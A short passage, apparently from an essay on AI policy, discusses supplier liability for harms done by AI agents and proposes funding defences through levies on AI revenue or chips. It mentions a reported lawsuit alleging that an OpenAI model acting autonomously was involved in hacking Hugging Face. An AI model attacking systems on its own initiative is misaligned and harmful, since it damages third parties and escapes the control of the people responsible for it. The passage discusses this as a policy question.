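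Courts can hold AI suppliers liable without their consent. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying that its AI acted autonomously. If they win, developers will have a stronger reason to control their agents. In a market with many suppliers, however, victims might not be able to tell whose model harmed them, or the supplier might have no money to pay damages. Courts could still hold a bank or hospital responsible for the agents it chose to use, since it is easy to find and has assets.

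Defences such as screening DNA orders and repairing software would help whichever model an attacker used, but somebody has to pay for them. Utility law also offers a precedent for funding them. American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in places that would otherwise be too expensive to connect. A 1 per cent levy on Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $330 million. A levy on model sales would miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines, so a government that expected AI to become a commodity would do better to put the levy on chips.
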